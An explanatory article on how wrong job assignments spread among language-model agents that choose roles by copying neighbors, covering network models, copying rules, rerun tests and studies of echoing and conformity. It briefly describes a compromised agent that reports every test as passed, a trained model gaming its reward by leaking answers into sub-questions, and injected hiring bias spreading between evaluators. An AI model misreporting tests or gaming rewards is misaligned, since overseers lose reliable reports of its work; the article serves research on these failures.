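# How role errors spread when AI agents choose jobs by copying their neighbors

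## AI agents, their jobs and the ways they copy

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses what to do next. The model processes a description of the situation, picks an action such as running code or sending a message, receives the result, and repeats the process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps the loop running.

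In a multi-agent system, several such agents work together. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the system by its parts: the agents, a shared environment, rules for exchanging messages, a map of who connects to whom, and policies for working together. Developers build these systems because a long task can require more kinds of skill than one agent's prompt can cover without conflict.

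Designers often assign jobs to AI agents in advance. In some teams, though, each agent picks its own job and can base its choice partly on what the agents around it are doing. Mistakes can then spread, because an agent that is in the wrong job, either by error or because an attacker has compromised it, may be copied by any agent that can see it. How many agents follow depends on how they copy and which agents each one can see.

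### How an agent comes to hold a job

An agent's role, or job, is the part of the team's work that it currently treats as its own. The simplest way for an agent to get a role is to be assigned one. A designer can write the role into the agent's prompt before work starts, which Qi and colleagues call static role allocation, or a lead agent can hand out jobs as the task unfolds. ChatDev, a system modeled on a software company, has agents with preset roles for planning, coding and testing. But an assigned role is only sentences in a prompt, and as *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) points out, nothing forces the agent to follow them. *ATC* (2026) reports that agents that stray from their role often move toward another agent's function.

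An agent can instead choose its job by looking at the state of the task. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes 16 copies of Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, writing a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) with no agent in charge. Each agent looked at the project, usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and claimed it by writing a small file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Carlini did give a few agents standing jobs, such as writing documentation or removing duplicate code, so the team mixed assignment with choice. The team produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of about $20,000.

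Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also offers a version of this. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent that writes a task list and can assign tasks from it. A teammate that finishes one task can also claim the next available one itself. The feature is experimental and off by default.

Agents that read the task to choose their jobs may still all choose the same one. Carlini's agents worked well together while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant job, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The agents made this correlated choice without copying one another, because they were built alike and faced the same problem. Carlini then had an established compiler handle a random majority of the files in each run, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

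Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a small scale in *Theory of Scene*. Two copies of one model had ten steps to collect eight colored balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. With the model's randomness setting at zero, the pair never completed the task. Labeling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help, because the labels did not specify which agent should take which balls.

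Identical reasoning makes it harder for agents to pick different jobs, but it helps when they must accept the same tie-break. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents on a grid exchanged their rankings of possible goals. Agents that wanted the same goal then each nominated a winner, without discussing it. Five of the seven models tested agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. A dozen agents in the same wrong job look the same from outside whether or not any of them copied, so a count of wrong jobs cannot by itself show that an error spread.

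The remaining way to get a job is to go by what other agents do. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared several forms of this with central assignment:

- In the sequential protocol, agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then names a role for itself or sits the task out.
- In the broadcast protocol, all agents announce an intended role at once, then make a final decision knowing everyone's intentions.
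- In the shared protocol, agents see who held which role on earlier tasks and choose simultaneously.

With eight agents, the sequential protocol scored 0.724 for quality, as judged by another language model on a scale from 0.25 to 1. A coordinator that assigned roles scored 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. Dochkina attributes the shared protocol's low score to agents duplicating roles because they could not see what the others were choosing at that moment. That is probably part of the reason, but later agents in the sequential protocol could also build on finished work, which would raise quality even if their roles were no better chosen. In a separate comparison with fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when it chose its own role (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5, an open-source model, did worse (0.519 against 0.574).

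Dochkina's sequential agents looked at what their predecessors had done and filled the gaps. A copying agent responds to the same information in the opposite way. If it sees a neighbor testing, it starts testing too. This can be reasonable, since the neighbor may have seen something the agent hasn't, but it tends to worsen the imbalances between jobs that gap-filling tends to correct.

Some evidence suggests that agents adjust their behavior to the agents around them even when nobody mentions roles. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models into a group chat about a project, with a prompt that gave each agent little beyond its own name and the others' names. Behaviors such as taking the lead or agreeing appeared in 64.3% of messages, compared with 4.2% when the same models worked alone. Teams of eight copies of one model behaved much more uniformly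 than the mixed teams, with an average similarity between agents' profiles of 0.85 compared with 0.56, where 1 means the same mix of behaviors. El Kandoussi measured conversational habits, so the results don't show how readily agents copy each other's jobs.

Larger simulations come closer to actual jobs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Project Sid, in which up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft sorted themselves into farmers, miners and guards. They also caution, rightly it seems, that the agents may have retrieved this division of labor from the models' training data, which surely contains plenty of villages with farmers and guards, instead of working it out among themselves.

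### Twelve agents on a network

We can model who copies whom by treating each agent as a node and drawing a link wherever one agent can see another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) does this for messages, using an arrow from agent j to agent i to show that i can read what j writes. Many models of copying simplify this by making every link two-way. An agent may see very little. In the system described in *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent has its own evidence and short records from the agents it links to, but it has no list of members and does not know how large the team is.

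Each agent i also has a role, z<sub>i</sub>. The number of agents in each role is the team's role mix, and the task needs a particular mix. Designers sometimes set this mix themselves. In *SwarmSys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents find suitable tasks without a central controller, but the eight-agent team always has one explorer to propose approaches, six workers and one validator to check results. In a simplified version with four agents randomly matched to tasks, accuracy on exam questions was 56.3% with distinct roles and 43.2% without them.

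The running example is a team of 12 agents, in two versions. In the three-job version, a piece of software needs 4 builders, 4 testers and 4 reviewers. If one builder takes up testing by mistake, the team has 3 builders, 5 testers and 4 reviewers. If another builder copies the first, the team has only 2 builders, half the number it needs, and 6 testers, more than it can use. Some copying would harm this team even without an initial mistake, because the team needs its members to do different jobs.

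The two-role version removes that complication. All 12 agents should hold role A, but one, the seed, holds role B. Few real teams look like this, but the setup is useful because the only number to track is the count of agents in role B. If that count is above one, the error has spread, provided the extra agents would not have chosen B anyway.

The 12 agents could sit in a ring, where each sees the agent on either side. They could form a star, where one agent in the middle sees all the others, who see only that agent. Or they could form a complete network, where every agent sees all the others. An agent's degree is its number of links, and a hub is an agent with far more links than most, like the one in the middle of the star.

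Unlike degree, which describes one agent, the spectral radius measures how strongly the links across the whole network multiply a small spread. It is the largest eigenvalue of the link table, a grid with a 1 wherever one agent sees another and a 0 elsewhere. For small networks, it is easy to find by hand by giving every agent the number 1, repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of its neighbors' numbers, and tracking how fast the numbers grow.

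In a network of five agents, each agent starts with the number 1 and replaces it each round with the sum of its neighbors' numbers. In a ring, each agent has two neighbors, so every number doubles each round and the spectral radius is 2. In a complete network, each has four neighbors, so every number quadruples and the spectral radius is 4. In a star, the hub has 4 after one round while the outer agents still have 1, and after two rounds everyone has 4. This is an average doubling per round, so the spectral radius is again 2. The star has the same spectral radius as the ring with one link fewer because its hub receives from and passes to every other agent.

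With 12 agents the three networks separate:

| Network | Links | Degree | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 12 | 2 for every agent | 2 |
| Star | 11 | 11 for the hub, 1 for the others | about 3.3 (the square root of 11) |
| Complete | 66 | 11 for every agent | 11 |

If some agents influence their neighbors more than others do, measured strengths of influence can replace the 1s in the table. *Contagion Networks* (2026) does this for language-model agents that pass on preferences about how to evaluate work. It reports a spectral radius of 1.391 for three agents in a complete network, and it treats any value above 1 as a sign that a preference will cascade through the group.

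The spectral radius can be misleading for one-way networks. In a chain where each agent sees only the one before it, the sums and the spectral radius both shrink to zero, yet a mistake by the first agent can still reach the last. The chain has no loop that would send the mistake back and build it up.

### Four copying rules

Under a copying rule, an agent chooses its role based on what it sees of its neighbors. Suppose an agent in role A has four neighbors, three in A and one in B.

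In **pull copying**, the agent that might change roles picks one neighbor at random and adopts that neighbor's role. It has a one in four chance of moving to B.

In **push copying**, an agent picks one neighbor at random and recruits it to its own role. When an agent in B recruits, each neighbor's risk of being switched to B depends on how many links the recruiter has. If it has ten, the risk is one in ten each time it takes a turn. Push and pull copying are nearly the same process when every agent has the same number of links, but they differ in a star. An outer agent's only neighbor there is the hub, so it copies the hub under pull and recruits the hub under push.

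In **majority-following**, the agent looks at all its neighbors at once, and its chance of adopting a role rises steeply with the share of them who hold it. The conformity strength, β, sets how steeply. At β = 0 the agent ignores the majority. At a high β it almost always joins the larger group. If three of its four neighbors are in A, its chance of moving to B is then much lower than the one in four it would have under pull copying. But once most of its neighbors are in B, a high β makes it more likely to move to B than pull copying would, which hurts the team.

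In **threshold copying**, an agent adopts a role as soon as a set fraction of its neighbors holds it, and otherwise keeps its current role. The basic version involves no chance. If one of an agent's four neighbors holds role B, the agent always switches to B when the threshold is one quarter and never does when it is one half.

Each rule must also specify when agents update. They may all update together in rounds, as they do in *From Spark to Fire*, or one at a time, so that a later agent sees an earlier one's switch before choosing. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents search a grid for high payoffs while watching their neighbors. They move simultaneously, which the paper lists among its limitations because taking turns might change how quickly agents converge and how much the network matters.

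A language-model agent doesn't normally run any of these rules as code. It reads text about its neighbors and writes a reply, and a copying rule is at best a good summary of how agents reply. Different models, or one model with different prompts, may need different summaries. No published experiment seems to have planted a role error among role-copying agents and then varied the network. The nearest, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), seeds one agent and varies the number of links, but without role copying. The rest of the evidence comes from related experiments on mirroring, herding, conformity and the spread of errors.

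## What counts as a role error and as a cascade

An agent has a role error when its job conflicts with what the task needs, with its own abilities or with its instructions. A team can have role errors even when every job looks properly filled. A cascade occurs when later agents hold the wrong role because earlier ones did, and would not have held it otherwise. Many agents can end up in the wrong job without a cascade if none of them followed another.

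### Four kinds of role error

The three-job team of 12 needs 4 builders, 4 testers and 4 reviewers. Suppose a tester and a reviewer swap jobs, and the new tester has no permission to run code. The team still has 4 agents in each job, but the wrong agent holds a job that the team needs.

Too many agents can also hold one job, as when a builder takes up testing by mistake. In a team of fixed size, a surplus in one job means a shortage in another. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the surplus and the shortage as separate risks. In role allocation failure, unclear instructions lead agents to duplicate work. In competitive task avoidance, the agents could cover every task between them, but none of them chooses a task whose reward is low for the time it takes. Low rewards can therefore leave a job unfilled even when agents don't copy each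 other.

An agent may have the right label but do a different job. If one of four reviewers starts rewriting the code it should be checking, the records still list four reviewers, but only three are reviewing.

The last case is a compromised agent that never changes jobs again. An attacker might make one builder switch to testing, keep testing whatever the others do, and report every test as passed. At any one moment, this team looks the same as one where a builder switched to testing by mistake. The difference appears only over time, because the builder that made a mistake can still go back to building.

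A study could track these errors by measuring the share of agents in the wrong job at each round and the distance from the needed role mix. The distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the share of agents in each job and the share the task needs. With 3 builders, 5 testers and 4 reviewers, the gaps are 1/12, 1/12 and 0, so the distance is 1/12. One of the twelve agents would have to switch jobs to repair the mix.

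| Role error | The 12-agent team | Agents in the wrong job | Distance from the needed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong agent in a needed job | A tester and a reviewer have swapped | 2 of 12 | 0 |
| Too many agents in one job | 3 builders, 5 testers, 4 reviewers | 1 of 12 | 1/12 |
| Right label, wrong behavior | One reviewer is rewriting code | 1 of 12 | 0 by label, 1/12 by behavior |
| Compromised agent that will not move | 3 builders, 5 testers, 4 reviewers, in every round | 1 of 12, or more if others follow | 1/12, or more if others follow |

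### Measuring behavior behind the label

Mismatches between label and behavior are the hardest of these errors to catch, and the team's results may improve while they happen. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a pair of models to answer questions. One model was supposed to split each question into simpler ones, and a much weaker model to answer those. The training rewarded only a correct final answer. The first model increasingly wrote the answer into its sub-questions, so the weaker model only had to copy it. The share of sub-questions containing the answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60, and accuracy rose too. When the researchers held the first model to its role, 86% of the apparent gain in accuracy disappeared.

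A model that was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage had a similar problem. When the passage was replaced with one that implied the opposite answer, the model followed the evidence 86% of the time before training but only 54% afterward, barely above the 50.6% expected from a model that ignores passages altogether. Neither model copied a neighbor's role, since the reward alone produced the change. But a study that judged roles by the quality of the team's output would have missed both errors.

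Cao and colleagues define role drift through the effect of the role prompt on the model's next word (strictly, its next token, which may be part of a word). They compare the word's probability under the role prompt with its probability under a neutral prompt:

u = log(probability with the role prompt) − log(probability with the neutral prompt)

If the role prompt doubles a word's probability, u is log 2, or about 0.69, and if the prompt makes no difference, u is 0. Role drift is a change in these values during training. The measure is precise, but it requires access to the model's word probabilities and assumes that the role prompt worked properly to begin with.

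*ATC* instead scores each message an agent produces, so it also works for models whose internals are hidden. It defines role drift as a breach, in a single turn, of a written contract about what the role may do. Its "role-drift energy" is a weighted sum of four quantities: distance from the agent's own role (weight 1), overlap with other agents' roles (1), kinds of statement the role may not make (0.5), and broken contract rules (0.75). Turns that annotators marked as drifted averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on these quantities, for a weighted total of 1.47. The average total for stable turns was 0.36. An agent's cumulative drift is the sum of its scores over time, with more weight on recent turns.

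The evidence in *ATC* that straying agents move toward one another's functions is a correlation of 0.76 between the distance and overlap scores. This fits with agents copying a partner's role, but the correlation probably comes partly from how overlap is measured. The score counts overlap with all the other roles combined, and in a team of ten those roles include many functions. A message far from its own role will often overlap with some of them, whether or not the agent was imitating anyone.

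Incentives can also make roles unstable. Huang and colleagues describe agents that abandon their assigned roles when the team shares rewards and penalizes idleness. They also report that teams did worst when instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents followed clear assignments and adapted to very vague ones, but when instructions were partial, their attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they had.

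### How often role faults occur

The best count of reported faults comes from Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They collected 22,848 closed issues, which are mostly bug reports, questions and requests, from 21 open-source projects, and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Of these, 36 (3.8%) were role issues, made up of 30 errors in assigning roles and 6 wrong role labels in logs. They counted some related problems separately, including 7 reports of tasks that did not reach the right agent and 4 of tasks that agents carried out more than once.

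These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents hold the wrong job. In the example given for a wrong label, the software had recorded a user's message as coming from the assistant, so "role" there means who is speaking in a chat, not which job an agent has. Wrong jobs may also be underreported, because developers report the faults they notice, and they are much more likely to notice a crash than a reviewer that has started building.

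Scoring every turn gives a very different result. In the twelve-agent teams that *ATC* tested on simulated office tasks, only 67.4% of turns were consistent with the agent's role when the agents had role prompts and no other control. Nobody had planted an error in these teams, so anyone studying cascades has to expect a good deal of drift even without one.

### Rerunning the team without the seed

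To test whether a seed caused the drift, a researcher can run the team again with the seed agent starting in the right job and see whether the other agents still end up in the wrong one. The seed agent should stay in the team because removing it would also change the number of agents and the links between them, and either could affect the result.

In the two-role version of the example, 11 agents start in role A and the seed starts in role B. Suppose an average of 3.2 of the other agents end up in B over many runs, compared with 2.1 when the seed starts in A instead. The seed then accounts for 1.1 of the 3.2, and the other 2.1 would have ended up in B anyway.

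Researchers who trace failures in multi-agent systems already use this kind of test. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) keeps a failed run unchanged up to a chosen step, replaces one agent's action with the ideal one, and lets the agents continue from there. The decisive step is the earliest one where this replacement turns failure into success. Finding the ideal action is often difficult, but for a planted role error, the ideal action is to take the job the agent should have had.

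A single rerun proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same team can behave differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore measures how a change at one step shifts the distribution of outcomes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo, a rerun without the correction, because agents sometimes recover on a second try anyway. Suppose four agents drift in the original run and only one drifts after the researcher corrects the seed. If only one drifts in the placebo rerun too, there is no evidence that the correction helped.

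The test has practical limits. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that full reruns take a lot of resources and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Repeating them many times averages out the noise but takes even more resources. If a team has two seeds, correcting one may do nothing because the other is enough to keep the error going, so the researcher has to correct them together as well as separately.

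Judging who led whom by reading the logs is unreliable, though it would be easier. *ReplayRCA* cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that on existing tests of failure tracing, always blaming the last step matches the labeled answer 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures whose cause a replay could confirm, that shortcut did about as well as chance.

### Failures that look like a cascade

A faulty output can do great damage down a chain of work without changing any agent's role. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. None of this would have happened if the forecasting agent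 had read the chart correctly, so the error spread, but every agent kept its own job. The rerun test therefore has to compare the agents' roles, because comparing costs or output quality would wrongly count this as a role cascade.

Several agents can drift into the wrong job independently. If each of the 11 other agents has a 10% chance of drifting by itself, an average of 1.1 will drift, with at least one drifting in 69% of runs and at least two in 30%. Runs without a planted seed would show the same rate of drift, so a researcher who plants a seed and then finds two more agents in the wrong job might easily conclude by mistake that the error had spread.

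Correlated choice can also look like a cascade. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from conformity, in which agents influence each other as they interact. In another of their invented examples, five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss the same new scheme. Because all five agree, the result looks reliable, but correcting one would not help the other four.

The variation between repeated runs helps distinguish independent failures from correlated ones. Suppose again that each of the 11 agents has a 10% chance of drifting. If they drift independently, the number that drift has a standard deviation of about 1, so most runs have between zero and two. If they always drift together, nine runs in ten have none and the tenth has all 11. The average is still 1.1, but the standard deviation is 3.3. A cascade can also make the number vary widely, since some errors die out and others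 spread through the team. Identifying a cascade therefore also requires the comparison runs that have no seed.

### The symmetry trap

The clearest experiments on correlated choice are by Yuan and colleagues, who had two identical agents collect balls. With or without Leader and Follower labels, the agents reasoned their way to the same obvious ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Raising the randomness setting separated them on some steps but made them less reliable when they needed to choose the same ball. The researchers call this double problem the symmetry trap. The agents were choosing targets, which is similar to choosing jobs whenever the team needs its members to spread out.

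Identical agents can spread out by chance only up to a limit. Suppose N agents each pick one of K targets at the same moment, all using the same probabilities. They are most likely to pick N different targets when every target is equally likely. If two targets have unequal probabilities, replacing both with their average leaves each agent just as likely to pick one of the pair. But two agents become more likely to take one each, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Evening out the probabilities therefore never lowers the chance that the agents all pick different targets.

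With equal probabilities, the first agent can pick anything. The second avoids the first agent's target with probability 1 − 1/K. If it does, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on until the last agent, which has to avoid N − 1 targets. Multiplying these gives the bound:

P(all different) ≤ (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If three agents choose independently among three jobs with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different jobs is at most 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22%. Two agents collecting eight balls have at most a 7/8 chance of choosing different balls on the first step, and at most a 27% chance of going four steps without a collision, which is the fastest way to collect all eight. A team of 12 agents can choose among three jobs in 531,441 ways, of which 34,650 put four agents in each job, so the team has at most a 6.5%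 chance of getting the right mix in a single simultaneous choice. Changing the model or the shared prompt cannot raise these limits as long as the agents keep choosing independently from the same probabilities.

To do better, the agents need different probabilities, and each needs to know which part of the work is its own. Yuan and colleagues compared two prompting methods that used the same view of the scene, the same history and the same Leader or Follower labels. In theory of mind, each agent predicts what its teammate will do and responds to that prediction. In theory of scene, each agent works out from the shared scene how the team should divide the targets, then takes the part that goes with its label.

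Theory of mind succeeded in 71.1% of episodes and theory of scene in 99.6%, averaged over three settings: the agents had to split the targets, take each target together, or do a mixture of both. In the first setting, which is the closest to dividing up jobs, the rates were 72.7% and 99.3%.

Agents that used theory of mind did worse because an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. Their predictions were right only about 30% of the time when they had to split the targets, compared with more than 90% when they had to meet on the same target. Agents that made no predictions also did well when they had to meet on the same target.

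Theory of scene still depended on the labels. With the randomness setting at zero and identical descriptions for both agents, it succeeded in 0.7% of the episodes in which they had to split the targets. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. The labels had made no difference by themselves, but they were enough once the prompt also included instructions for turning a label into a share of the work.

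Giving the agents different views of the scene can also separate them. In one test, one of the two agents received the target list in reverse order. Agents that reasoned about the scene and acted, without predicting anything, went from 40.7% to 94.7% success at splitting targets, but their success at taking targets together fell from 96.7% to zero.

The collisions on the first step cannot come from copying, because neither agent has acted yet. If a researcher forced one agent to reach for a different ball, the other would still make the same first choice, so the collisions are not a cascade under the rerun test.

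Cutting the links between agents would stop a role error from spreading by copying, but it could make correlated choice worse. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of identical agents to search a branching maze. Agents with similar habits tended to retrace the same paths, but agents that could message each other repeated nearly 50% less work.

Correlated choice also makes cascades harder to study. If a team of 12 identical agents already tends to end up with seven or eight testers, planting one more may make no visible difference. Before a researcher plants the error, the agents need labels, different views or some other way to settle into four of each job by themselves.

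## Do language-model agents copy each other's roles?

A role error can spread by copying only if agents tend to take on the roles they see around them. The evidence that they do is mixed. In long conversations between two agents, one often slides into the other's role. But agents that pick their own jobs in a team, and can see what others have already done, seem to look for different work.

### Agents that slide into their partner's role

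*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for copying. The researchers had pairs of agents negotiate a hotel booking, a car sale or a supply contract, with one agent acting for the customer and the other for the seller. Each agent had its own instructions, private goals and tools, and saw nothing of its partner except the messages. The researchers paired each of 22 versions of the customer agent (different models at different reasoning settings) with each of three versions of the seller, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

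An agent echoes when it abandons its assigned identity and talks or decides like its partner. In one example, a customer agent that was supposed to seek a good deal on a room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel agent accepted the package without reacting to the switch.

To detect echoing, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to check each completed conversation for an agent that had stepped out of its identity, and to identify the agent and the first message that showed it. People checked 150 of the conversations and agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that echoes often from one that rarely does, but GPT-4o's mistakes could account for much of the lowest rates.

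Echoing rates varied by model and domain. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in all three settings. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations, and GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. Model size doesn't explain the differences. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 11.5% in its small version and 9.1% in a much larger one, both lower than the rates of many bigger commercial models.

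More reasoning reduced echoing only slightly. Models that reasoned before replying echoed 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made almost no difference. Stronger role prompts had mixed effects. The most explicit prompt told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini-2.5-Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations.

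Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that often ended before the tenth turn. An agent reads its role prompt once at the start, and by the seventh turn it has read a lot of text written from its partner's point of view. The researchers suspect that the model's attention to its original instructions fades. However, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least, and when they did, they began around the third or fourth turn.

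Counting successful deals would have missed the echoing. About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so every case they found counted as a success, even though the customer could have gotten worse terms. Cao and colleagues found a similar measurement problem in their trained pairs of models.

The most effective remedy required each agent to fill in a form with two fields, first a short description of its own role and then its message. The software passed only the message to the partner, and echoing fell to 9%. The form probably works because the agent restates its role just before writing each message, however long the conversation. But the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining the form with their tools and included the model that echoed most, so comparing 9% with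 the average for all models exaggerates the benefit. The researchers also tried refreshing each agent's identity every few turns, but this disrupted the conversation.

In a team where agents choose their own jobs, the form might backfire. A builder that started testing by mistake would write "tester" before every message, which could keep it in the wrong job. If its neighbors could read that field, they would also have a clear label to copy.

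### Copying a partner or returning to a familiar role

It isn't clear that echoing is copying. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, but if agents were simply drifting toward their partners, both should have echoed at similar rates. The comparison is rough, because the sellers ran on only three models and the customers on many more. But Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favor the business side of such conversations. A customer agent that starts selling rooms may be returning to the helpful service role it learned in training, and it might do so whatever its partner's role.

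Pairing two customer agents would help show whether echoing comes from copying. If one of them still began to offer rooms, it could not have copied that from its partner. The study had no such pairing, so its echoing rates are best read as an upper limit on how often these agents copied a role.

The relationship between the agents also matters. The researchers also tested a doctor agent and a patient agent, who had no money at stake and no competing goals. Most models didn't echo. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations and the Gemini models in 15% to 18%, though the small Llama model's rate rose to 30%. The researchers think the doctor's clear authority may help keep the roles distinct. Builders, testers and reviewers on one team also share a goal, which makes them more like the doctor and patient than like two agents haggling over a car. But they usually lack that difference in authority, and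 each may be reading messages from several agents instead of one.

### Agents that keep their roles but start to agree

Agents can become more alike without changing jobs. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the members of a team different viewpoints and followed their judgments over five rounds. The study had three tasks: four agents reviewed code for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, four rated résumés, and three rated scientific papers. In each round, every agent gave a score with reasons. Between rounds, the résumé evaluators saw the team's comments, the paper reviewers saw a summary of the discussion and a reply from the paper's author, and the code reviewers saw a revised program.

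The researchers measured three changes in the scores:

- **Conformity** means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarization** means that the average score moves closer to an end of the scale.
- **Inertia** means that the average changes by less than it did in the round before.

As an example of all three changes, suppose four reviewers score a program 2, 3, 3 and 4 out of 5, then 3, 3, 4 and 4, then 3, 4, 4 and 4. The variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to about 0.19. The average moves toward the top of the scale, from 3 to 3.5 to 3.75, and its second rise is half the size of its first.

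The real teams, which ran on nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and Kimi families, did the same. In most settings, the variance fell to about half its starting value or less. In some, the average moved as much as half a point toward the end of the scale. In the last round, the average changed at most about a fifth as much as in the first.

Variance can fall even when agents don't follow one another. Reviewers who exchange good reasons should agree more afterward. In the coding task, the program also changed between rounds. A revision that fixed the flaws dividing the reviewers would have made their scores converge even if they had ignored each other.

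The hiring experiment is better evidence of influence because the researchers introduced the bias themselves. They told one evaluator to favor stereotypical hiring outcomes for two rounds, then removed the instruction. They measured the bias by comparing scores for 40 versions of each résumé that represented different genders and ethnicities. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers removed the instruction. It also spread when each evaluator ran on a different model.

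These evaluators changed their scores but kept their jobs, so the experiment concerns conformity in opinions. Such conformity can still keep an agent from doing its job. If a security reviewer starts approving code because the other reviewers do, the team has lost its security review, even though the agent is still labeled a security reviewer. In the coding task, the generated programs had up to 50% fewer security flaws overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common among the programs the reviewers approved.

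### Agents that find different jobs

When agents choose jobs one after another, they tend to choose different ones. In Dochkina's experiments, teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over many tasks, and 54% of role names appeared only once. With 64 agents, the total was nearly the same, at 5,010. On ten tasks, 16 agents working in sequence used 115 different names for at most 160 places, and some agents declined to take part.

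Agents duplicated roles in the shared protocol, where they all chose at once and knew only who had held which role on earlier tasks. They may have copied roles from those earlier tasks or made correlated choices, but they couldn't have copied each other's current choices.

Agents also abstained when they judged that they had little to add. In one experiment with the sequential protocol, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to abstain. These agents seem to have responded to the mix of roles, but some models do so more readily than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%.

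The count of role names probably overstates how different the agents were. "Security analyst" and "security risk analyst" would count as two roles, even if both agents did the same work. El Kandoussi avoided this problem by counting what agents did in the conversation. Their behavior varied more in teams of different models than in teams of copies of one model.

Small changes in the prompt could remove much of this variety. When El Kandoussi replaced neutral labels such as "Agent-A" with the models' real names, similarity in the mixed teams rose from 0.56 to 0.77. With no prompt, and so no names or list of the other members, it rose to 0.89. Removing only the list made no difference. The agents may need to be told who they are to stay different, although removing only an agent's own name raised similarity to 0.68, a change small enough to be chance.

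El Kandoussi also included a model that always failed, to see whether the other agents would make up for it. In 21 runs of the basic setup, they responded to the failure 13 times. Eight times they only remarked on the agent's absence, three times they redistributed its tasks, and twice they took them over. So agents do sometimes cover for a missing agent without instructions, but here they did so in at most five of the 21 runs.

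Agents working alone showed almost none of the counted behaviors, but this is weaker evidence that groups create distinct roles. Some of the difference was inevitable because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with.

Larger teams of identical agents have both specialized and crowded together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that received the same prompt and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, and over time they built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. They had a reason to spread out, because a separate agent accepted only flaws that nobody had already reported.

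Other experiments at Anthropic lacked that incentive. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The branch names look like correlated choice, since the agents started together. The choice of projects is harder to interpret, because the agents could talk to each other and some may have copied.

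The largest population is also hard to draw conclusions from. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) studied 90,704 agents on MoltBook, a discussion site for AI agents, over about three weeks in early 2026. They described each agent by five features of its place in the network, including how many agents it replied to and how often it connected separate communities. A clustering algorithm then sorted the agents into six groups. One group held 93.5% of them, active contributors made up another 4.9%, and most of the rest connected different parts of the site.

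The 85,000 agents in the largest group had little activity in common to copy and no shared task on the site that needed several jobs, so their similarity doesn't show that they copied one role. Yee and Koh warn that their measure of how cleanly the groups separate (0.91 out of a maximum of 1) is high largely because this inactive group is so big and uniform.

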